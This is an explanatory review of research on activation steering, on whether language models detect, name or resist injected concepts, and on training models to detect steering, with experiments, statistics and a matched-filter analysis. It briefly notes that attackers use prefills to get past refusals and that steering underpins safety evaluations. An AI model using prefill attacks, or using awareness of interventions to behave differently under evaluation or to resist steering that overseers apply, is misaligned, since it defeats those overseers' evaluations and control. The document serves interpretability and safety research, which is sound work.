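# Whether language models notice steering, resist it and redirect themselves

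## How a model is steered, and what it could notice

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal calculations while it runs. Researchers use it to study how models represent concepts, to shift a model's style, and increasingly to run safety evaluations. Most of this work assumes that the model cannot detect the steering, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, describe this assumption as common and rarely stated. Some behaviour casts doubt on it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, how to calculate a probability while steering it toward the concept "body positions". The model started writing about standing and sitting, stopped to say it had made a mistake, and returned to probability while the steering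 continued.

The model may have noticed the steering, or it may only have noticed bad text in its own answer. By then it had written a passage about body positions in an answer about probability, which it could read. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of what a language model computes and where steering can leave a trace.

### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (Gemma3-27B, an open-weight Google model, has 62). The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that someone adds at layer 30 carries through to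 every later layer unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Attention is the operation that lets one position in the text use information from earlier ones. At each layer, every position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current position's query with the keys of earlier positions and takes in a mix of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. The name can mislead here, because attention in this sense is arithmetic, and a model having it doesn't show that it notices anything.

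The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. If someone steers a model by adding a vector to a token's activation at layer 21, later layers compute different keys and values for that token, and these stay in the cache after the steering stops. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then switched the steering off and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. They had fixed the wording of the first turn beforehand, so the text could not reveal the answer and only the cache could hold a trace of the steering.

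In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of existing text. G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction* that the model never encounters the consequences of its own output at this stage, so it has no incentive to recognise its own writing. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. It often also includes reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well.

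### Building a steering vector

The intervention itself is one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation the model has computed, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The model then continues from $h'$ as if it had computed $h'$ itself.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) finds $v$ by running the model on two prompts, say one about love and one about hate, and subtracting one activation from the other. The result also reflects any other differences between the two prompts, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages over many pairs.

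A real activation has thousands of entries. Suppose it had three, and that a researcher wants a vector for "bread". She runs the model on two prompts about bread and two neutral ones, and at the same layer she records:

$$\text{bread: } (3, 1, 0),\ (5, 1, 2) \qquad \text{neutral: } (1, 1, 1),\ (1, 3, 1)$$

The bread activations average to $(4, 1, 1)$ and the neutral ones to $(1, 2, 1)$, so the difference of means is

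$$v = (4,1,1) - (1,2,1) = (3, -1, 0).$$

If she had used only the first prompt of each kind, she would have got $(2, 0, -1)$, whose last entry has nothing to do with bread. Averaging brought that entry to 0. Suppose the model then reaches $h = (0.5, 2, 1)$ on an unrelated question. With $\alpha = 2$ the steered activation is $(6.5, 0, 1)$, and with $\alpha = 4$ it is $(12.5, -2, 1)$. An $\alpha$ that is too small has no visible effect, and a very large one makes the model ramble about the concept or produce garbage.

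In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded Claude models' activations on prompts of the form "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted their mean activation over other words. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did much the same, using 152 neutral words as the baseline. Both took the activation at the end of the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the usual reason for using the last token, which is that attention has by then gathered information from everything before it.

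Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers. Lindsey got his best results at strengths of 2 and 4, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 20. But they extracted their vectors by a different method and added them at 22 layers, so the higher number doesn't show that they pushed five or ten times harder. Papers also differ in which tokens they steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa add the vector at the last token of the prompt, while McKenzie and colleagues add it at every token the model generates. Only the second set-up gives the model a continuing push to resist during its answer.

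McKenzie and colleagues also got most of their vectors from somewhere else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE latent, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as culinary terms. Steering with latent number $k$ means adding its direction:

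$$A \leftarrow A + b \cdot W_D[k]$$

This is the earlier formula in different notation, with $W_D[k]$ as the steering vector and $b$ as the strength. An experimenter can also use the dictionary to subtract a latent's current contribution and see which behaviour disappears. The dictionary's weak point is its labels. Software usually writes them, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that they are unreliable for many latents.

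Both constructions assume that one direction captures the concept, which is not always true. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found in two small models that a single direction is enough to switch refusal of harmful requests on or off, but that five directions together were not enough for refusal in general, as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. So a model may misname an injected concept because the vector does not fully capture it. Studies such as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) also repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same length, to check that the direction matters and not just the size of the disturbance.

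### Steering through the text

The other way to steer a model is to change what it reads. The simplest method is to give it an instruction. A less obvious one is a prefill, where someone else writes part of the model's turn and the model continues as though it had written those words itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of prefill: text inside the model's reasoning, the opening words of its answer, and a complete earlier reply that it never gave. Attackers use prefills to get past refusals, and evaluators use them to test whether a model will continue bad behaviour that it appears to have started.

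Text also affects a model through its activations, but its effects differ somewhat from those of activation steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats an instruction as a form of activation steering and finds that its effect on activations varies from token to token, which popular steering methods fail to reproduce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt could produce. We don't yet know how far these states are from those that prompts can produce, and they could be very close to them.

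Prefills and steering vectors leave different evidence that a model could notice. A prefill appears in the context, so the model can compare it with what it would have written. A steering vector leaves nothing in the text at first, though it may create an internal state that doesn't fit the text. Once the steered model writes an off-topic word, that word becomes part of the context too. Lindsey therefore does not count a report as introspective if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output.

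It is fairly well established that steering leaves evidence inside the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell disturbed runs from untouched ones. The probes separated the two perfectly at every depth tested after the disturbance, including the last layers before the answer. It is less clear whether the model uses this evidence. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected "pain" state changed the model's behaviour and could still be decoded where the answer forms, and training could teach the model to name it without error. Without such training, the model reported the state more often than in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

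### Four things a model might do

A model *detects* steering if it reports that an intervention took place, and *identifies* it if it correctly names the concept. It *resists* if it stays on its task, or returns to it, while the vector is still being added. With a prefill, resisting means moving back toward what it would have said without the prefill. A model exercises *internal control* if it changes its own activations in a requested direction, as measured by the experimenter.

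The results so far do not support reading these as stages of one process, in which a model first notices, then names, then corrects.

Models often detect an injection without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 different concepts into Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. When it claimed an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" in 74.8% of cases. The reverse also happens, at least in part. After Lindsey injected "ocean", a Claude model denied any injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Naming is easier than detection, since adding a "bread" direction late in the network makes the word "bread" likely whether or not the model has registered anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore measures naming separately, using a prefill in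 which the model already claims to detect a thought and only has to fill in the concept.

A model can detect steering without resisting it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to report injections, which it then did in 90.8% of trials with new concepts. When they steered it toward wrong answers on factual questions, it gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before the training. Side effects of the training may explain part of that increase. The prefill experiments show resistance without detection. In these, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes drops a preference that someone else wrote into its turn while still claiming the words as its own.

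A model's control over its own activations seems to be another separate ability. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and found the aquarium direction stronger in their activations than when he told them not to think about aquariums. Every model he tested showed this difference, including those that detected injections far less often than his best two. He notes that this ability may not need introspection.

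### Counting detections

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and asks the same question each time. Model A claims an injection in 40 of the injected trials and 42 of the others. Because it makes the claim about equally often either way, its claims give no evidence of whether an injection took place. Model B claims an injection in 11 of the injected trials and none of the others, so it misses most injections but is right each time it claims one. An experimenter who ran only the injected trials would wrongly conclude that Model A was better at noticing injections.

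The share of injected trials in which a model claims an injection is the detection rate, or true-positive rate. The share of untouched trials in which it does so is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{injection}), \qquad \text{FPR} = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no injection})$$

A model usefully detects steering only if its true-positive rate clearly exceeds its false-positive rate. Some papers combine the two into balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of unsteered trials that the model correctly identifies. Guessing gives 50%, while Model A scores 49% and Model B scores 55.5%.

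Models A and B are Gemma3-27B before and after post-training, with figures rounded from those in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The base model claimed an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one. At a modest steering strength, the post-trained model detected 10.8% of injections with no false positives. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a model trained for exactly this task reported all 100 interventions and made no false claims in 100 trials without one. That result shows that the scoring works and that a model can learn the task, but not that models do it without that training.

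The reliability of a measured false-positive rate of zero also depends on the number of control trials. Lindsey ran 100 control trials without injection for his production models. Lederman and Mahowald ran 30 for Qwen, compared with more than 60,000 trials with injection. Even if the true false-positive rate were 9.5%, 30 trials would produce no false claims about one time in twenty. Their best result, a detection rate of 53.9% with injection at layer 30, is well above that rate. But the detection rate at layer 80 was only 3.6%, so 30 controls are too few to show that the model detected anything there.

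Trials without steering cannot rule out the possibility that the vector makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check for this, experimenters also ask the steered model unrelated questions whose answer is clearly no.

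## Detecting an injected concept without training for it

Lindsey first published this experiment in October 2025 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He tested whether an assistant model with no training for the task would report a concept he had injected, and sometimes it did. Several later studies use almost the same wording as his to ask models about steering. Most of his figures rest on about 50 trials, which is few for a result that others rely on so heavily, so his control conditions matter as much as the main figure.

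### The injected-thought experiment

Lindsey tells the model that he is an interpretability researcher who can inject patterns, or "thoughts", into its activations, and that he will do so on half of the trials. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

Lindsey injects one of 50 randomly chosen words, which range from "bread" and "denim" to "secrecy" and "peace". He computes each vector by subtracting an average over 100 baseline words from the model's activations for the chosen word, and he adds it at the same layer he took it from. The injection starts at the line break before the question and continues through every token of the answer, so the model processes only the explanation without steering. He tests layers spread evenly through each model and strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for every combination.

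Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the injected concept or something closely related, and reported the injection before or while naming the concept. The rule about order excludes responses in which the model denies an injection, says the word and then changes its answer. The grading instructions are lenient in accepting "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word, which is hard to tell apart from an ordinary urge to talk about it.

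Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials at its best setting, which was a strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. A strength of 4 worked about as well. After an injection of "constellations", for instance, it said it was suddenly aware of constellations and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

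With 50 trials, 20% is about ten successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The 20% is also the best result from a search over many settings, and such results tend to overstate the true rate slightly. Zero false claims in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. These uncertainties don't undermine the basic finding, since even 11% is well above 3%.

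Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The other Claude models did worse, with no clear link between their capability and their performance. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, and some of these often claimed injections that had not happened. The base models also made such false claims fairly often, and none of them did better than chance, which suggests that post-training matters.

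Most trials fail, and how they fail depends on the strength of the injection. When it is weak, the model usually denies that anything happened. When it is too strong, the concept takes over the answer. Injecting "dust" made the model report a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one, and injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At even higher strengths, the text becomes garbled. The useful range lies between these extremes and varies by word. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Detection rates also vary a lot by concept in Gemma3-27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* sorted 500 concepts and found that the model detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

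### Duller explanations

To check whether the vectors simply make the model answer yes, Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no. Half were about facts, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. Opus 4.1 answered yes no more often than without the injection.

Injecting "bread" might also produce a yes indirectly, by making the model more likely to write about bread. The only natural way to do that in answer to Lindsey's question is to claim an injected thought and then say what it is about. He therefore changed the last line so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, which let it mention bread without claiming an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%). That is close enough to the original result to make this explanation unlikely,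 though 50 trials are too few to reveal a modest effect.

Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials, so detection can't depend only on the size of the disturbance. But Lindsey also reversed his concept vectors, and at strength 4 the model detected these about as well as the originals, although a reversed "bread" vector has no obvious meaning. The words the model gave for the random and reversed vectors, such as "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. Perhaps a vector only has to lie along directions the model uses to be detected, whether or not it represents a concept.

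In all these trials, Lindsey had just explained to the model what an injection is. When he left out the explanation and asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only 2 of the 50 responses suggested any awareness of the concept. One described "grand concert halls or amphitheaters" after he injected "amphitheaters", and the other was about memory after he injected "memories". The additional yes answers might mean that the model noticed something it couldn't name, or that steering makes its answers to open-ended questions less stable. The 20 control questions can't settle this, because most have answers so obvious that a small push wouldn't change them.

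### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. *Accuracy* requires that the model's description of its internal state be true. *Grounding* requires that the description depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model's statement that it is a transformer-based language model is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned the statement in training and would produce it whatever its internal state. *Internality* requires that the state influence the description through processing inside the model, not through text the model has already written. *Metacognitive representation* requires that the model represent the state as a state, for instance as "a thought about love", before or while reporting it.

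The successful trials meet the first two criteria. The model correctly says that it detects an injected thought and correctly names the concept, and both answers depend on an injection that Lindsey controls. Opus 4.1 often adds that the thought feels artificial, or that someone seems to have switched it on, but the experiment can't check those remarks.

Internality is the reason for the rule about order, and one failure shows why the rule is needed. After an injection of "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then said that its mental state "feels like my typical amphitheaters", broke off with "wait, that's odd", and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The final report is accurate, and it is grounded, since without the injection the model would have had no amphitheaters to remark on. But by then the word was already in the answer, where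 it made no sense, so anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion without access to the activations. Anthropic draws the same contrast with "Golden Gate Claude", its 2024 demonstration of a model that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge under steering and seemed to notice only after seeing itself do so.

The internal state may still have played a part in the correction, because the vector was active when the model wrote "wait". To test this, an experimenter would have to show the model the same words without the vector. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* does this with its "pain" direction in three small open-weight configurations. The model answers a neutral task under steering and is then asked in a new turn what changed. In one version the vector is applied again to the earlier text, and in the other the model sees only the answer it wrote under steering.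 At the highest strength and with a prompt like Lindsey's, Llama-3.1-8B named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. In eight trials it reported some kind of change with the vector but not from the text alone, and the reverse never happened. So in this setup the internal state contributed a little to detection and almost nothing to naming.

Lindsey says he does not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation. If he injected "love" and asked the model what it was thinking about, the vector alone could make it answer "love". Asking whether there is an injected thought makes it harder for the vector alone to produce the correct answer, because "yes" is not a word about love. Something in the model has to turn the injected state into a judgement about that state. Lindsey acknowledges that this judgement could be as simple as "this doesn't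 fit here". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reran a version of his prompt and found that models could not reliably tell an injection from a matched change to their input.

### Asking after the steering has stopped

Lindsey's model answers while the vector is still acting on it, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues remove the vector before they ask their question. Their main model is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. The first turn of the conversation contains an explanation much like Lindsey's and a fixed, nearly empty reply. They add the vector at layers 21 to 42 only while the model processes this turn. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, start its reply with "The answer is", and measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

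Any effect of the injection has to come through the key-value cache, so this set-up meets the internality criterion by design, whereas Lindsey had to rely on a grader to enforce it.

At first, injecting a concept barely changed the probability of "yes", which rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the first turn that explains how later tokens can draw on earlier internal states through the cache and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The document raised balanced accuracy from 50.1% to 69.6%, but even with an injection, "no" was still the more likely answer on average.

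### The logit lens

An experimenter who only sampled answers to the plain question would conclude that Qwen detects nothing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked inside with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It takes the conversion into next-token probabilities, which a model normally performs after its last layer, and applies it at an earlier one:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

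Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

In Qwen, the injection begins to affect the probability of "yes" at around layer 48, several layers after the last steered layer. The difference between injected and untouched runs peaks at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approaches 100%. It then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. The two larger models the researchers tested show a similar drop near the end.

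The lens shows that sampled answers can miss an effect that is large a few layers earlier, but not that the model knows about the injection and keeps quiet. The final layers are as much a part of the computation as the earlier ones, so a high probability at layer 60 is not an answer that the model has reached and withheld. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and argued that readings of this kind show only that the effects of steering persist. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage claims to unusual abilities, and they offer two other explanations, but they test none of the three.

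### Which concept it was

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They asked it to choose from a numbered list of nine concepts plus "no injection", and read the probabilities of the digits. They shuffled the list and repeated each trial five times. Because the answer is a digit, a lingering tendency to write the injected word, such as "truth", would not produce the right answer.

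They scored the results with mutual information, which measures how much the model's prediction $Y$ reduces uncertainty about the injected concept $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

$H$ is uncertainty measured in bits. Nine equally likely concepts give $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so scores range from 0 for a useless predictor to 3.17 for a perfect one. The best result was 1.66 bits, which leaves 1.51 bits of uncertainty, about as much as a choice among three equally likely concepts ($2^{1.51} \approx 2.8$).

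This is good evidence that the cache carries information about the particular concept and not just random noise, but weaker evidence about what the model can report. The 1.66 bits come from a logit-lens reading at layer 62, before the signal fades, and from a prompt under which the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. The score also doesn't show how much the results varied between concepts. With that prompt, the reading picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". With the document on introspection and the accurate description of the injection, the score was 1.05 bits, up from 0.61 without the document.

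### Control questions that moved

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reused Lindsey's 20 control questions but separated out four that Qwen answers unreliably. Three of these involve common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and the fourth asks whether the model can remember earlier conversations. With the accurate description of the injection, answers to these four shifted by as much as 25.8 percentage points, while answers to the other 16 shifted by less than 0.2.

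With the document on introspection, the question about injected thoughts shifted by 39.1 points, more than any of the controls. In several other conditions, the confusing questions shifted more. Injection therefore seems partly to shift answers the model is unsure of, which may well include its answer about whether it detects an injected thought. This also bears on Lindsey's result, because a control set of mostly easy questions will tend to understate this effect. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes" by only 0.24 points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for the concepts.

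The researchers also ran an exploratory test more relevant to safety, on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that some models pick up from fine-tuning on a narrow task. They built a vector from the difference between Qwen and a version of it fine-tuned in this way. Injecting this vector raised "yes" by only 2.0 points on questions about injection, but by 16.6 points on questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They do not count this as detection. A model that can detect the injected concept "truth" may therefore still miss the kind of change that an evaluator would most want it to report.

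### How much depends on the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested six conditions: the document on introspection, no document, filler text in mock Latin, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in human psychology. They combined each with four descriptions of the intervention, for 24 prompts. With the accurate description, only the document on introspection helped Qwen-32B much, and none of the other conditions raised its balanced accuracy above 57%. That would make sense if the model were using the document's explanation.

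The larger models do not fit this story. The table gives balanced accuracy for all three under the accurate description, where 50% is chance.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B improved with every document, including the one about gardening, so the document's content can't have mattered much. Llama-3.3-70B did well with no document but fell below chance with the one on introspection. With that document, the rate at which it reported an injection rose to 97% in runs without one, compared with roughly 73% in runs with one, a figure calculated from the balanced accuracy.

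The wording of the question matters just as much. Qwen-32B reached its highest accuracy, 84%, when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and filled the document slot with mock Latin. But a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was still active, without representing that anyone had put it there. Qwen also reached 84% when the prompt included the document on introspection and falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights, which was better than it did with the true description. A yes from Qwen can therefore be evidence that something happened without showing that the model knows what it was.

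### Models from 2026 and models that see images

Lindsey tested Claude models released before Sonnet 4.5, so his 20% figure describes systems that are now more than a year old. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) adapts his experiment to six models that accept images as well as text, two of which, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-4B, came out in 2026. Each model receives a plain grey image and fills in three fields: the main object it sees, whether it detects an injected thought, and what the thought is. The vector acts only while the model writes its answer.

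They set the strength relative to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1 and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the activation, so $\alpha = 0.2$ adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation. They also added a baseline that Lindsey's study lacks, in which they applied the same steering but asked the model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. If the model produces the concept just as often in this baseline, steering alone could explain why it names the concept correctly in the main test.

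| Model | Reports an injection | False claims | Reports it and names the concept | Names it as the first word to come to mind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 1 of 151 | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0 of 51 | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0 of 151 | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 0 of 151 | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Gemma is the only one of these models that names concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than under steering alone. Its best setting came from a search over 50 concepts, but on 100 new ones the success rate fell only from 38% to 33%, on a slightly looser measure of naming. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B makes no false claims and reports more than a quarter of injections, but it rarely names the concept. Producing a concept and reporting its injection can be largely separate abilities. Qwen3.5-4B almost never reported an injection, even though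 the vector was strong enough to put the concept into its answer 21.3% of the time when it only had to say a word.

Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models become more capable. The newer Qwen models do worse here than Gemma, which is from 2025, but they don't test his suggestion well because they are small compared with the leading systems. Some other recent results don't measure detection. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which tested two models with recurrent layers, Mamba-3 ranked the injected word first in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron did so in 93 of 99, but the evaluator had prefilled the claim to detect a thought.

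Images also allow a harder version of another of Lindsey's tests, in which he injected a word while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the word and still copy the sentence correctly. Gemma is much worse at separating an injected concept from a picture. At the strength used in the table, it listed the concept as something it saw in the grey image in 22.7% of trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 51%. These trials raise the amphitheater problem again, because the model lists what it sees before it says whether it detects a thought. They are included in the table's detection figures but not in its naming figures.

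When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and it correctly named the thought in only 2.7% of trials. With a paraphrased prompt, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had injected nothing. It offered associations with what it saw, such as "loyalty" for a dog. With the original prompt, Gemma had made only one false claim in the table's 151 trials, which used almost the same pictures. A near-zero false-positive rate under one wording of the prompt is therefore weak evidence of the rate under another.

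## How detection is computed

Activations vary from prompt to prompt even without steering, so a detector has to distinguish an added vector from an unusual but natural activation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa treat this as a problem in classical signal detection and ask how well the best possible detector would do. They then train models to detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines the harder case of a model that detects some injections without having been trained to.

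### The best possible detector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa assume that the unsteered activation $H$ for a prompt $x$ follows a bell curve in many dimensions:

$$H \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the activation to expect for prompts like $x$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely activations scatter around it in each direction. Steering moves the centre of the curve by $\alpha v$ and leaves the scatter as it was. The detector sees one activation $H'$ and has to decide which of the two curves it came from. To do this it compares how probable $H'$ is under each:

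$$\log \frac{p(H' \mid \text{steered})}{p(H' \mid \text{not steered})} = \alpha\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(H' - \mu(x)) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the activation, so the decision comes down to a single number:

$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(H' - \mu(x))$$

Engineers call this a matched filter. It subtracts the activation that the prompt would normally produce, gives less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot, and measures how far the remainder points along $v$. The detector reports steering when the score $s$ exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-positive rate detects more injections.

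Let $\delta = v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$. Without steering, $s$ averages 0, and with steering it averages $\alpha\delta$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\delta}$ in both cases, so the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{\alpha\delta}{\sqrt{\delta}} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

This quantity, the signal-to-noise ratio, settles how well the detector can do. If the cut-off lies $z$ standard deviations above 0, then

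$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi(z), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi(\alpha\sqrt{\delta} - z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If $\delta = 1$ and the false-positive rate is 1%, $z$ is about 2.33. The detector then catches $\Phi(-1.33)$, or about 9%, of injections at strength 1, 37% at strength 2 and 95% at strength 4. These aren't measurements of any model, but they show how sharply detection can rise with strength.

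Detection also depends on the direction of the vector. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the strength is 2. If the variance of activations along $v$ is 0.25, then $\delta$ is 4 and the detector catches 95% of injections. If the variance is 4, then $\delta$ is 1 and it catches 9%.

This detector is given the steering vector, the expected activation for the prompt and the usual scatter around it. A language model would have to learn substitutes for all three. But $s$ is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries minus a baseline, which a neural network can compute easily. To identify the concept as well, the model would need one such filter for each candidate concept and would pick the best match. So this argument gives good reason to expect that training can produce a detector, but not much reason to expect one in a model without that training.

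### Training models to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models on injections of 500 concepts, at strengths from 0.5 to 16. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took about four hours per model on one GPU. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name an injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The remaining quarter was split equally between runs with no injection and runs with random vectors. The correct answer for a random vector was that there was no injection.

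They then tested the models on 121 concepts that the training had not included.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Names the concept after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
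| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models falsely claimed an injection in the main test, which used 125 control trials per model. That is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In other tests, Gemma 2 9B made false claims in 4% to 6% of control trials when the researchers varied which prompt token they steered, and in every control trial when they trained it on injections a quarter of the way through the network.

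Detection rises with strength only roughly as the formula predicts. Gemma 2 9B detected no injections at strength 0.5, although its training had included that strength. It detected 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. If we choose $\delta$ so that the ideal detector catches 56% at strength 1 with 1% false positives, it should catch 14% at strength 0.5 and over 99% at strength 2. Many other kinds of detector would also show a steep rise, so this result supports the matched-filter picture only weakly.

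The training damaged some of the models badly. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Shrinking the trained change to 90% of its size raised the score to 33.2% with no loss of detection. Shrinking it to half raised the score to 78.1% but lowered detection to 43%. None of this helped the models resist steering.

### Why the angle matters

The more specific prediction of the matched filter is that a detector built for one direction will miss an equally large push in another. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by computing vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaling them to the same length. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely each vector's direction matched that of the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

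| How the vector was found | Cosine similarity to the training vectors | Detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same method as in training | 1.000 | 89% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.287 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

PCA finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most. Here, the activations came from 17 prompts about each concept, such as requests to define it or write a story about it. Unlike the training vectors, the resulting axis does not necessarily point from neutral words toward the concept.

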